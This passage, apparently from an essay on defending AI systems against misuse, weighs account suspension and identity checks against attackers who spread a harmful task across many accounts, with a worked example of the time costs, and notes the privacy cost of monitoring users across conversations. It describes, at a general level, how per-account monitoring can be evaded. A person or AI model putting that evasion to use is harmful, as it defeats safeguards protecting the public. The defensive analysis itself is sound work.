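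Suspension also works only if opening a new account takes time or money. Sun and colleagues list reliable links between identities and a price for new ones among the few measures that would change their result, along with control over how people can use the answers. Suppose a task needs 100 pieces, and a company closes each account after its tenth suspicious request, so the attacker needs ten accounts. If each account takes five minutes to open, all ten take less than an hour. If each one requires a three-day identity check, and the attacker can go through only one check at a time, all ten take a month.

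The same check would make every honest newcomer wait three days and shut out people who have no documents or don't want to show them. The company would also have to keep a record of what each person had asked for, perhaps for months. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users. Linking someone's questions across conversations and accounts is more intrusive than filtering a single answer without storing it.
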